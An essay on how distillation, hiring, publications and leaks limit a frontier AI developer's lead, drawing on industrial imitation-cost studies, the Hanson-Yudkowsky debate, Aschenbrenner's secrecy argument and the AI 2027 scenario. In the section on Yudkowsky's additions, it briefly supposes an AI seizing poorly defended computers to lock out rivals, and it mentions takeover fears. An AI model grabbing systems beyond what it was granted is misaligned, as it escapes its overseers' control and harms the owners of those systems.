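# Distillation, Imitation and Leaked Research as Brakes on an AI Lead

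## What an AI lead is and how others copy it

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and the frontier is the highest capability any of them has reached at a given time. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and a developer below the frontier that can learn from the leader is a follower. In 2026 the leaders have been American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the followers that attract the most attention are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. A leader spends money to find out what works. Followers can often get much of the same knowledge for less, and how much they have to spend affects how long a lead can last.

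### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn input text into output text. Training sets those numbers. Training, testing and running models all take computing work, called compute, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

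Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict this text. This takes billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and training rewards success. Developers also use RL to get models to write a long reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer.

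Frontier developers publish little about what each stage costs, so the best accounts concern Olmo 3, a family of smaller open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which documents nearly everything about them. The largest has 32 billion parameters. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and the later stages took about nine days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million.

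The sum leaves out most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the whole project, which covered two model sizes, at 8.34 million chip-hours. Of these, 82.2% went to trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings. At the same $2 an hour, the full bill would be nearly $17 million, not counting the cost of generating artificial training data on a separate supercomputer.

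The share of time spent on experiments differs between stages. In pretraining, the team spent about two hours on experiments for every hour of the final run. In mid-training, a shorter round on selected data, it spent about 39 hours for every hour of the final run. For RL, experiments took 91 to 93% of the total. The later stages take relatively little compute to run once, but finding the right recipe takes many experiments, so a follower who already has the recipe saves proportionally most there.

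Olmo 3 is far from the frontier, but company accounts show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of each developer's research compute budget went to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. Over roughly the following year, it was 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of FLOP may be somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

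Compute, data and knowledge all go into a model, and they differ in how easily one developer can take them from another. Compute is physical, so a follower can't copy a leader's data centre, and a chip in use for one company's training run isn't available for anyone else's. Anyone can gather text from the web as data, but human-written examples and well-designed RL tasks cost money to make. Followers can also train on text produced by a leader's finished model.

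The knowledge is mostly algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of a method, data recipe or design choice that gives more capability for the same compute. Finding out which data mixture works best, or which reward a model can exploit, may take thousands of experiments, but the answer can often be explained in a short conversation. Economists use the word spillover for the benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Compute and knowledge aren't entirely separate, since a leader uses compute to gain knowledge every time it runs an experiment. A follower hopes to get that knowledge without running the experiments.

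### Two measures of a lead

The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower at one moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The two can move in opposite directions, though people often quote one as if it determined the other.

A common measure for both is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a good score on a hard test counts for more. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, appeared. The best older, non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

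If the leader advances at a steady pace, the gap is that pace multiplied by the lag. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind while the frontier moves at 6 points a year. The gap is 6 points. Now suppose the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year and the follower cuts its lag to 8 months. The gap is now 14 × 8/12, or about 9.3 points. It has grown by more than half even though the lag has fallen by a third. To keep the gap at 6 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to about five months.

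*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), a paper on rich and poor economies, illustrates the same effect with racing cyclists on a descent. Two riders thirty seconds apart are separated by more road once both are going faster. For an AI developer, the time lag indicates how soon others will have a given ability, whether lucrative or dangerous. The capability gap better indicates what the leader can do today that nobody else can.

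Real progress is less steady than in the example. According to Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by four months and 8 points on average. Multiplying the pace of progress by the lag would give less than 5 points, so this shortcut is only approximate.

Lumpiness also means that the measured lag depends on the method. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, with an ECI score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. It came 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the date when a proprietary model first reached at least the follower's score, which here would give 4.4 months. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught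 Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both sides, and got about six months from an early estimate of Kimi K3's score.

The calendar lag is a backward-looking measure. scaling01 distinguishes it from a forward-looking version, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. Both are usually based on release dates, which can understate a lead. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it.

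### The channels of copying

Followers learn from a leader in at least five ways:

- They can put questions to the leader's model, collect the outputs and train their own model on them. Developers call this distillation, although in the strict sense the word means training a student model on the teacher's output probabilities and not just on its text.
- They can hire the leader's staff, who know which ideas worked and also which ones failed.
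- They can read its publications and study any open-weight models it releases. An open-weight model is also a starting point for further training and a teacher that its maker can't switch off.
- They can pick things up in informal talk, since researchers at rival companies know one another and gossip.
- They can learn from the bare news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens this to the four-minute mile: after one developer makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and pour effort into it.

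Each channel gives a follower something different. Outputs are data that a follower can use without understanding how the leader produced them. A former employee brings knowledge, which is of little use without the compute to apply it. News of a success may not reveal the method, but it shows a follower where to direct its experiments.

Theft of model weights is a separate matter. The thief gets the finished model without learning how to build one, and defending against such theft is a computer security problem.

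Copying also takes time. Epoch AI point out that even a follower that knew how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months. The leader keeps working in the meantime.

### What copying costs

The imitation cost ratio is what a follower spends to reach a given capability divided by what the leader spent to reach it first. A ratio of 0.2 means the follower spent a fifth as much as the leader, and a ratio of 1 means copying saved nothing.

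The economist Edwin Mansfield and co-workers measured this ratio for ordinary industrial products in 1981. They collected data from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and counted everything from applied research to plant, equipment and marketing. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost about 0.65 of the original outlay on average and took about 0.70 of the time. But the cost ratio varied widely. It was either below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half the products, and for about one in seven the copy cost at least as much as the original. In many of those cases the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products that patents do not disclose. The figures for 14 of the products are less certain because they had no imitator yet, and the innovating firms estimated what copying would cost.

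Nobody has a comparable survey for AI models, but the spending figures allow a rough calculation. If a follower knew every choice behind a model in advance and only had to repeat the final training run at the same price, its compute bill would be about 18% of the original for Olmo 3 and about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The OpenAI figure understates the relative cost of copying, because the company's other research spending also went to models it never released and to basic research that may prove useful later. But a follower could spend even less if training on the leader's outputs let it use a smaller final run.

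Actual followers don't look much like this ideal copier. If copying had spared them most of the search, final runs should take up a large part of their budgets. Yet MiniMax spent more than three quarters of its research compute on other things, and Z.ai nearly nine tenths. Denain and Wu find some support for the idea that followers can catch up cheaply in MiniMax's higher share for final runs, and none in Z.ai's, but they don't conclude much from only three companies. Some of the other spending may have gone on original research. Still, the shares make it hard to believe that copying currently removes the need for experiments.

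### When a lead feeds itself

A ratio well below 1 would be enough to erode a fixed lead, but an AI lead can help the leader extend it. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more compute for the next one. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A leader can also use its best models in its own research before anyone else has models as good.

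In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines whether an early lead in advanced AI limits itself or reinforces itself. Sytsma simulated two competing economies under a wide range of assumptions and found both outcomes. In some simulations, diffusion and imitation eroded the early lead. In others, a modest lead compounded until the follower could no longer contest it. This did not require self-improving AI, because wide use of the technology and reinvested profits could be enough. The model assumes that advanced AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, so the results show what is possible under those conditions and don't forecast when it would happen.

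The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lead of 10 points would grow by 5% a month through such feedback. Without copying, it reaches about 18 points after a year. If copying closes 3% of the gap each month, the lead still grows, to nearly 13 points. If copying closes 8%, the lead shrinks to about 7. Closing a fixed number of points each month would soon stop being enough, because the leader's monthly gain grows with the lead. To hold down a compounding lead, copying must keep giving followers a large enough share of each gain, even as models become more capable and more expensive.

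There are three main views on whether copying can limit an AI lead. The first is that advances leak or become reproducible so quickly that no developer stays far ahead for long. The second is that a leader whose AI speeds up its own research can pull away faster than imitators can absorb its advances. The third is that the amount of compute each developer has determines who leads, and copying only narrows the gap.

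## The view that copying keeps any lead short

The economist Robin Hanson argued for this view in 2008, in a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve its own design so fast that it outclassed everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that AI could make the world economy grow far faster, but he doubted that one project could keep the gains to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from both sides.

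### Hanson's argument from small parts

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that builds tools to help it build better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. In "Friendly Teams" (15 November 2008) he compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart had understood by 1962 that computers could help to improve computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights", more than one team can supply however early it starts. Those insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

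Hanson made the same point about minds in "Is the City-ularity Near?" (2010). A city works well only when a great many details are right, so nobody expects a planner to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build one vastly better than New York. He thinks the same is true of minds, so he expects them to improve gradually.

Hanson explained what this means for a race most clearly in "Friendliness Factors" (16 November 2008), which lists 15 conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. One, which he called lumpy design, is how much quality depends on a few crucial choices. The more it does, the more competitors differ. Information leaks reduce these differences, and so do shared standards, because they help competitors understand and use what leaks.

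When progress comes in small pieces that leak independently, leaks nearly always shrink a lead but almost never remove it. Suppose a leader makes its training 2.7 times as efficient, and any single discovery has a 60% chance of reaching a follower. If the gain came from 100 tricks worth 1% each, the follower picks up about 60 of them, improves by a factor of 1.8 and stays behind by a factor of about 1.5. If the whole gain came from one discovery, the follower has a 60% chance of drawing level and a 40% chance of being 2.7 times behind.

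In "Shared AI Wins" (6 December 2008), Hanson explained why he expected leaked knowledge to be usable. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs built to different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge on one, after which competitors work on small variations. Academics might gain from doing things their own way, but commercial developers try harder to match standards and share sources. He expected groups that shared improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

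A day later, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson separated a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers mostly use the same architecture, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others". He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly a project can find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by a factor of about a million, and he considered even that far too little for the takeover Yudkowsky feared. He had seen no evidence that so many insights would come so close together.

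About fifteen years after the debate, the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored its predictions and found that Hanson did better on this part. Designs did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the Transformer. An improvement to the Transformer can help with speech, images and text. Content also moves between systems more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Developers routinely reuse one network's internal representations for other tasks and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Hanson did much worse on Cyc, a huge database of hand-coded facts. He expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but the leading systems did not need it.

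Convergence helps a follower use an insight it already has, but doesn't give it new ones. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but the leader may keep its next advance secret. Hanson's contrast between sharers and loners also leaves out companies that read everyone else's papers but publish little of their own, which is the best position for a leader. Such a company gives up much less than UberTool would by working alone.

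Another problem with the comparison to cities is that cities are hard to copy. Anyone can visit New York, and Hanson himself reckoned that whoever could create the same thing on another stretch of land would make trillions of dollars, but nobody has done it. Having many small parts makes it hard for anyone to leap ahead, but it can also make copying hard. The best evidence on how much a copier saves comes from manufacturing.

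### What copying cost manufacturers

The 1981 survey by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner covered only legal copying and found an average ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost of about 0.65. The economists chose firms more or less at random from the major companies in four industries in the American Northeast, then chose from the products those firms had recently introduced. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the launch of its product, so the average time ratio of 0.70 excludes any months the imitator spent unaware of the original or undecided about copying it.

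Patents often did little to slow imitators. Mansfield reports that rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. The firms in the study estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, with increases of about 30% in prescription drugs and about 7% in electronics and machinery. They thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

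Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that a few large firms were less likely to dominate an industry when its products and processes were easy and cheap to imitate. The link was surprisingly close, although the data were limited. If it holds for AI and models are cheap to copy, no developer should stay dominant for long.

Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) then examined how quickly information reaches rivals. Data from 100 American firms suggested that rivals learn of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of what a new product or process is and how it works generally leak within about a year.

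Even after a firm learns how a rival's product works, it needs time and money to copy it. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business. They asked how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market, and what it would cost as a share of the innovator's research and development (R&D) spending. They asked separately about major and typical innovations. The table shows how many lines of business had each median answer for unpatented products.

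| Median answer | Typical new product | Major new product |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication costs half the original R&D or less | 67 of 127 | 18 of 127 |
| Duplication takes a year or less | 85 of 129 | 25 of 129 |

For major unpatented products, the most common answers were that copying costs 51 to 75% as much as the original R&D and takes one to three years. The executives also thought that few firms could do it, usually three to five for a major innovation and six to ten for a typical one. These figures are opinions about whole industries, not records of particular projects, but they agree fairly well with Mansfield's figures on how much patents add to the cost of copying.

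Studies find that ideas spread more slowly when they measure how long other firms take to use them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures this spread by citations and finds a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield notes that some important new techniques took more than ten years to reach all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing. A lead ends when the first capable follower catches up, so neither the typical lag nor the time to reach every major firm is a good measure of how long a lead lasts.

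The record supports the claim that innovators rarely keep a product to themselves, but gives less support to the claim that copying is cheap. At the manufacturing average of 0.65, a follower would need a budget about two thirds the size of the leader's to match everything the leader does. Z.ai's yearly spending on research compute was only about 4% of OpenAI's, so at that ratio it would have been able to copy only a small part of what OpenAI did. Either AI is much cheaper to copy than the products in Mansfield's sample, or most of OpenAI's spending went on things a follower didn't need to reproduce, or both.

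### How far the record carries over to AI

Mansfield's cost figures include factories, equipment and marketing, so they may not carry over to software. A follower in AI builds no production line, though it does need data centres. But factories can't be the main reason copying was expensive. Levin and colleagues asked about R&D costs alone, and executives in most lines of business still estimated that copying a major product would cost more than half as much as developing the original.

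A better reason to expect AI to leak more is that the product itself supplies some of the material for a copy. The executives rated reverse engineering at 4.8 out of 7 as a way to learn about a rival's products, but only 4.1 for its processes. A company that buys a competitor's machine can take it apart, but still has to work out how to make one. A language model answers questions about almost anything, including mathematics, programming and the training of language models, and a follower can use the answers as training data. A closed model is harder to inspect than a machine in one respect, though, because customers receive only its answers.

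The workforce may matter just as much. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, points out that in many industries the know-how engineers need is too specialised to appear in print, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors making similar products. Relatively few researchers have trained a frontier model, and they can take what they know from one company to another. Levin and colleagues found that hiring a rival's researchers was only a moderately effective way to learn about its products, at 4.1 out of 7, and talking to them scored 3.6. A firm's own independent research scored highest, at 5.0. Executives in AI might rank these differently, since a training recipe is easier to remember than the details of a chemical plant. But even in industries where information leaked within a year, copiers mostly learned by doing research, and they needed what economists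 call absorptive capacity, the ability to use other people's findings.

AI developers also buy much the same hardware. Nvidia sells its chips to competing companies, where export rules allow, and a trick that saves one company computing time will often do the same for another. This is close to what Hanson meant by shared standards.

The best argument on the other side is that complex products are expensive to copy. Levin and colleagues found several industries where copying was expensive even though patents gave little protection, including guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery. They suggest that these products have too many complicated parts to reverse-engineer cheaply. A frontier training system, with its data pipelines, reward design and thousands of chips working together, could well belong in this group. News about AI methods probably travels faster than news about industrial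 processes did in the 1970s and 1980s, but it is less certain that followers can act on it much more cheaply.

### Leads measured in months

The most serious objection to this view is that leaks may come too late to matter in AI. In manufacturing, leaks that took a year were quick enough to limit leads that would otherwise have lasted several years, but AI developers release new models every few months.

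Mansfield's averages can show the size of the problem, if we assume that a company decides to develop a product when it begins the research. Suppose a product takes 36 months from first research to launch. A rival hears of the decision after 15 months, starts at once and needs 0.70 of the original time, or about 25 months. It launches in month 40, four months behind the leader. Now suppose the project takes 12 months. News of the decision would still take 15 months to reach the rival, but the launch reveals the product in month 12, so the rival starts then. It needs about eight and a half months and finishes that far behind. The lag has doubled even though the project takes a third of the time, and the leader could be more than two thirds of the way through its next model when the rival launches. For the lag to shrink in proportion to the project, the rival would have to hear of the decision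 after five months.

Hanson's posts suggest a reply, since he never assumed that information leaks at a fixed speed. In "Friendliness Factors" he noted that the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly through shared standards, and he thought this was a good sign for the next big change. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the first involved no firms or inventors.

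Current lags support this view more firmly. The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by four months, half the lag in the 12-month example. Something has therefore sped up followers as well as leaders. It could be faster leaks or the followers' own research, and we can't tell which from the lag alone.

The other part of the reply is that acceleration need not favour the leader. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson pictured developers with real customers, common standards and shared content, all speeding up together. If better AI makes research faster and the leader sells that AI to everyone, followers' research gets faster too. Some channels of copying can keep up, since a follower can start querying a new model on the day it launches. Channels that depend on people switching jobs or on completing a training run are slower to change. Followers can shorten these steps only with tools they have,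 so Hanson's reply works best if the leader sells its strongest research models soon after building them.

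## The view that a leader can outrun its imitators

In 2008, Yudkowsky worried about a leader that does not sell its strongest research tools. He did not dispute that leaks and shared standards limit a lead. When Hanson posted his list of factors, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added several of his own, and much of his argument depends on those additions.

### Yudkowsky's additions

One addition was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Engelbart's mouse helped his team only a little in designing better tools, because human brains still did most of the work and the tools did not improve those brains. An AI that is good at designing AI would improve the designer. In his comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky used recursivity and cumulative advantage to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team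 did not. A project with such an AI could use each improvement immediately without needing to sell anything, so rivals may see nothing to copy until its lead is large.

Another was structure variance. The more differently competitors build their systems, the more their results vary. This matters most if, as Yudkowsky believed, a few deep insights into how to build a mind matter more than Hanson's thousands of small ones. A follower that missed one of those deep insights, or couldn't fit it into its own design, would stay far behind.

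He also thought that competitors share less when each wants to be the first to reach a "Holy Grail" than when rewards grow gradually with progress. Some advantages also can't be copied. Any number of developers can use a good design, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep everyone else off them.

Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantage faster than human teams with tools. Developers' designs have since converged, which counts against structure variance. But if one developer's insight now works at another, the leader has more reason to keep its insights secret. Later versions of the argument depend heavily on whether the leader can do so.

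### Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a leader could stay ahead by keeping its methods secret. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his long essay on the future of AI, he estimated that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year. He expected American developers to be years ahead by default, so their secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He guessed that American export controls on chips tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, but that leaks roughly offset this. He also expected developers to run short of internet text and to need a new approach, such as reinforcement learning or artificial data. He thought a follower without that approach would be stuck however many chips it had.

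Aschenbrenner thought followers had done so well because developers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. The leading developers had since stopped, and he expected the gap between open and proprietary models to grow much wider unless the leaders' secrets leaked. At the time they leaked easily. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, researchers talked at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could offer any of these researchers $100 million to join it.

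He thought developers could fix this, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. He gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in the business had told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's edge.

The claim about 10 to 100 times more compute needs a long lead. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, cite the same threefold yearly gain for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a factor of 10 takes about two years and a factor of 100 about four. If better methods explained all of the open-weight models' four-month lag, they would be worth a factor of only about 1.5. (Followers' own methods may be further behind than this if training on leaders' outputs props up their scores.)

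The large multiples become plausible again if research speeds up. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000, into one year. At that rate, a lead of just under five months would equal a factor of 100 in algorithmic progress.

His essay describes the industry in 2024, and parts of it are out of date. RL did become central to frontier models, but Chinese developers soon trained reasoning models too, and open models have stayed close to proprietary ones. This doesn't refute him, because he warned that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. The short lag could mean that secrets leaked, as he warned, or that they were never that valuable.

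Developers also seem to guard their methods more deliberately now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the basic precautions. METR, an evaluation group, got unusually deep access from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

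### Followers in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned this view into a month-by-month scenario called AI 2027. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and its best developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research, and by early 2026 these models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster.

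When rivals' public models catch up with Agent-0, OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a stronger model it has already been using internally. Chinese spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets, but China still falls behind on algorithms because its weaker models help less with research. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, but China steals the weights a month later.

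In this story, the follower stays fairly close to the leader by copying methods, but has to steal a finished model to compete for the lead again. The organisers of the AI 2027 war games, in which participants act out what happens next, start them after the theft, with China running its own copy of the model and research speeding up on both sides. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recounts that later in the scenario AI does all the research and progress is 50 times faster than when the scenario was written. A one-week lag would then equal almost a year of progress at the old pace.

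Measured progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace in February, then raised the estimate to about 75% by July after more data came in.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months in raw capability. The group thought much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans had discovered. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted.

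Those estimates give a rough idea of how much the followers gain from new American work. If the calendar lag is steady, Chinese developers are now progressing as fast as the leaders. Without new American work to copy, they would need 12 months to make the progress that the leaders made in four to eight, so their pace would fall to between a third and two thirds of its current rate. They could still copy existing models during that year, so copying as a whole contributes more than this drop suggests.

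In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They expect the leader's research to accelerate enormously, but they also think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI this capable, and maybe the weights. In August the group had suggested that American developers might end up with a bigger lead if they slowed down while improving their security.

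### The argument as four premises

The case that a leader can outrun its imitators comes down to four claims:

1. A leader can keep its algorithmic insights secret.
2. It can keep its best models for its own use.
3. AI does much of the research, so a developer with a better model makes faster progress.
4. The leader's gains arrive faster than they spread to followers.

Secrecy depends mostly on people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain an insight, and the experts they consulted rated human intelligence and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible even for unskilled attackers. They also doubt that a company can rely on protecting a few of its most valuable secrets, whereas Aschenbrenner hoped to watch a few dozen insiders closely. The relevant evidence is what researchers take with them when they change jobs, what they tell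 friends at other companies, and what papers reveal. A company may also keep a secret from commercial rivals and still lose it to an intelligence service.

A company can hold back a model more easily than it can keep a secret, because it decides when to sell access. So far the delays look short, like Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview. How much a longer delay would achieve depends on how much followers learn from a model's outputs and how long the leader can do without the revenue. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that would remove this advantage by letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. Customers would then usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it.

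The case that AI does much of the research is now far stronger. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than twofold, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends on compute for training and experiments. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have achieved this. If that is right, a follower with weaker models couldn't match the speed by hiring more researchers. But the figures come from one company, and outsiders can't check METR's main reasons for crediting AI because Anthropic redacted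 them. The argument also assumes that followers get less of a boost from the models available to them, which nobody has measured as closely.

Whether gains come faster than they spread is the hardest of the four to judge, because a widening capability gap need not produce a long calendar lag. Suppose a follower stays six months behind a leader, and measure the gap in months of progress at the leader's original pace. Each month, copying closes 10% of the gap, or 0.6 months of progress, and the follower's own research supplies the other 0.4. Now the leader doubles its pace, while the follower's own research continues at the same rate. The gap widens until copying supplies 1.6 months of progress each month, which happens when the gap reaches 16 months. The leader now makes that much progress in eight months, so the lag has grown by only a third while the gap has nearly tripled. If the leader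 worked at ten times the original pace, the gap would level off at 96 months of progress, with a lag of less than ten months.

A lag of a few months therefore doesn't show that copying is limiting a fast leader's advantage. The example also assumes that copying keeps closing the same share of the gap however wide it gets. Followers would fall further behind than in the example if they couldn't absorb that much, and less far behind if faster research helped them copy. Measured lags can show whether followers are keeping up so far, but we can only explore what would happen at ten times the present pace with formal models of accelerating research.

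### What secrecy costs the leader

The main objection is that a leader can't lock everything down and still work at full speed. Good researchers may not want to join a company that monitors them and restricts their freedom to leave. Dividing the staff into compartments stops them from learning from one another, which slows the work if progress depends on many small insights. A withheld model also brings in no sales.

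Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two cost little, and an ordinary company could probably manage the third, which adds programmes against insider threats and divides up the computer network. The top two could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for model weights, because insights are in people's heads and conversations. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post, likewise predicts that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot.

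In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a country does better to tighten security and keep a lead that grows at 90% of full speed than to lose the whole lead to theft. He accepted that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single company competing with others, and called this a tragedy of the commons. He also argued that tightening security early would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown later.

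The answer works if strict security slows the leader by only about 10%. A leader that has doubled its pace and gives up a tenth of it still moves at 1.8 times the old rate. But if strict security halved its speed, the leader would lose the whole benefit of its AI researchers before any follower had copied anything. The comparison also assumes that without strict security everything leaks at once, but actual leaks are partial and take time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mainly with one another, so none of them has much reason to adopt strict security alone.

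Automation could make secrecy easier. If AI does most of the research, fewer people need to know how it works, and AI agents don't socialize with people from other labs or take jobs with rivals. But automation doesn't replace the sales a leader loses by keeping its best model to itself. The automated researchers need a great deal of compute, and a rival with a slightly weaker model can sell to the leader's customers and spend the money on chips.

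## The view that computing power decides and copying only narrows the gap

Automated researchers and the experiments they design both need chips. Some analysts therefore think that compute determines who leads in AI. They argue that copying brings followers closer to the leader, but that followers can't catch up without comparable compute. Epoch AI made the clearest case for this view in April 2026, in "Keeping up with the GPTs".

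According to Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to get ten times as much out of every chip to keep up. Epoch AI consider three ways to do this: inventing better methods, replicating the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, a new method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

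### Three ways around a shortage of compute

A follower could get ahead only through invention. A shortage of chips encourages developers to economise, and they lose less when a risky idea fails than a leader with much larger training runs would. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the analyst Brendan Burke on one result. Burke credits Chinese developers with an order-of-magnitude cut in the calculations in attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of a text to the others.

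Epoch AI still expects the companies with more compute to innovate faster. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods, including the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. A follower that finds a good idea may not keep the advantage for long, because leaders read its papers and study its open models.

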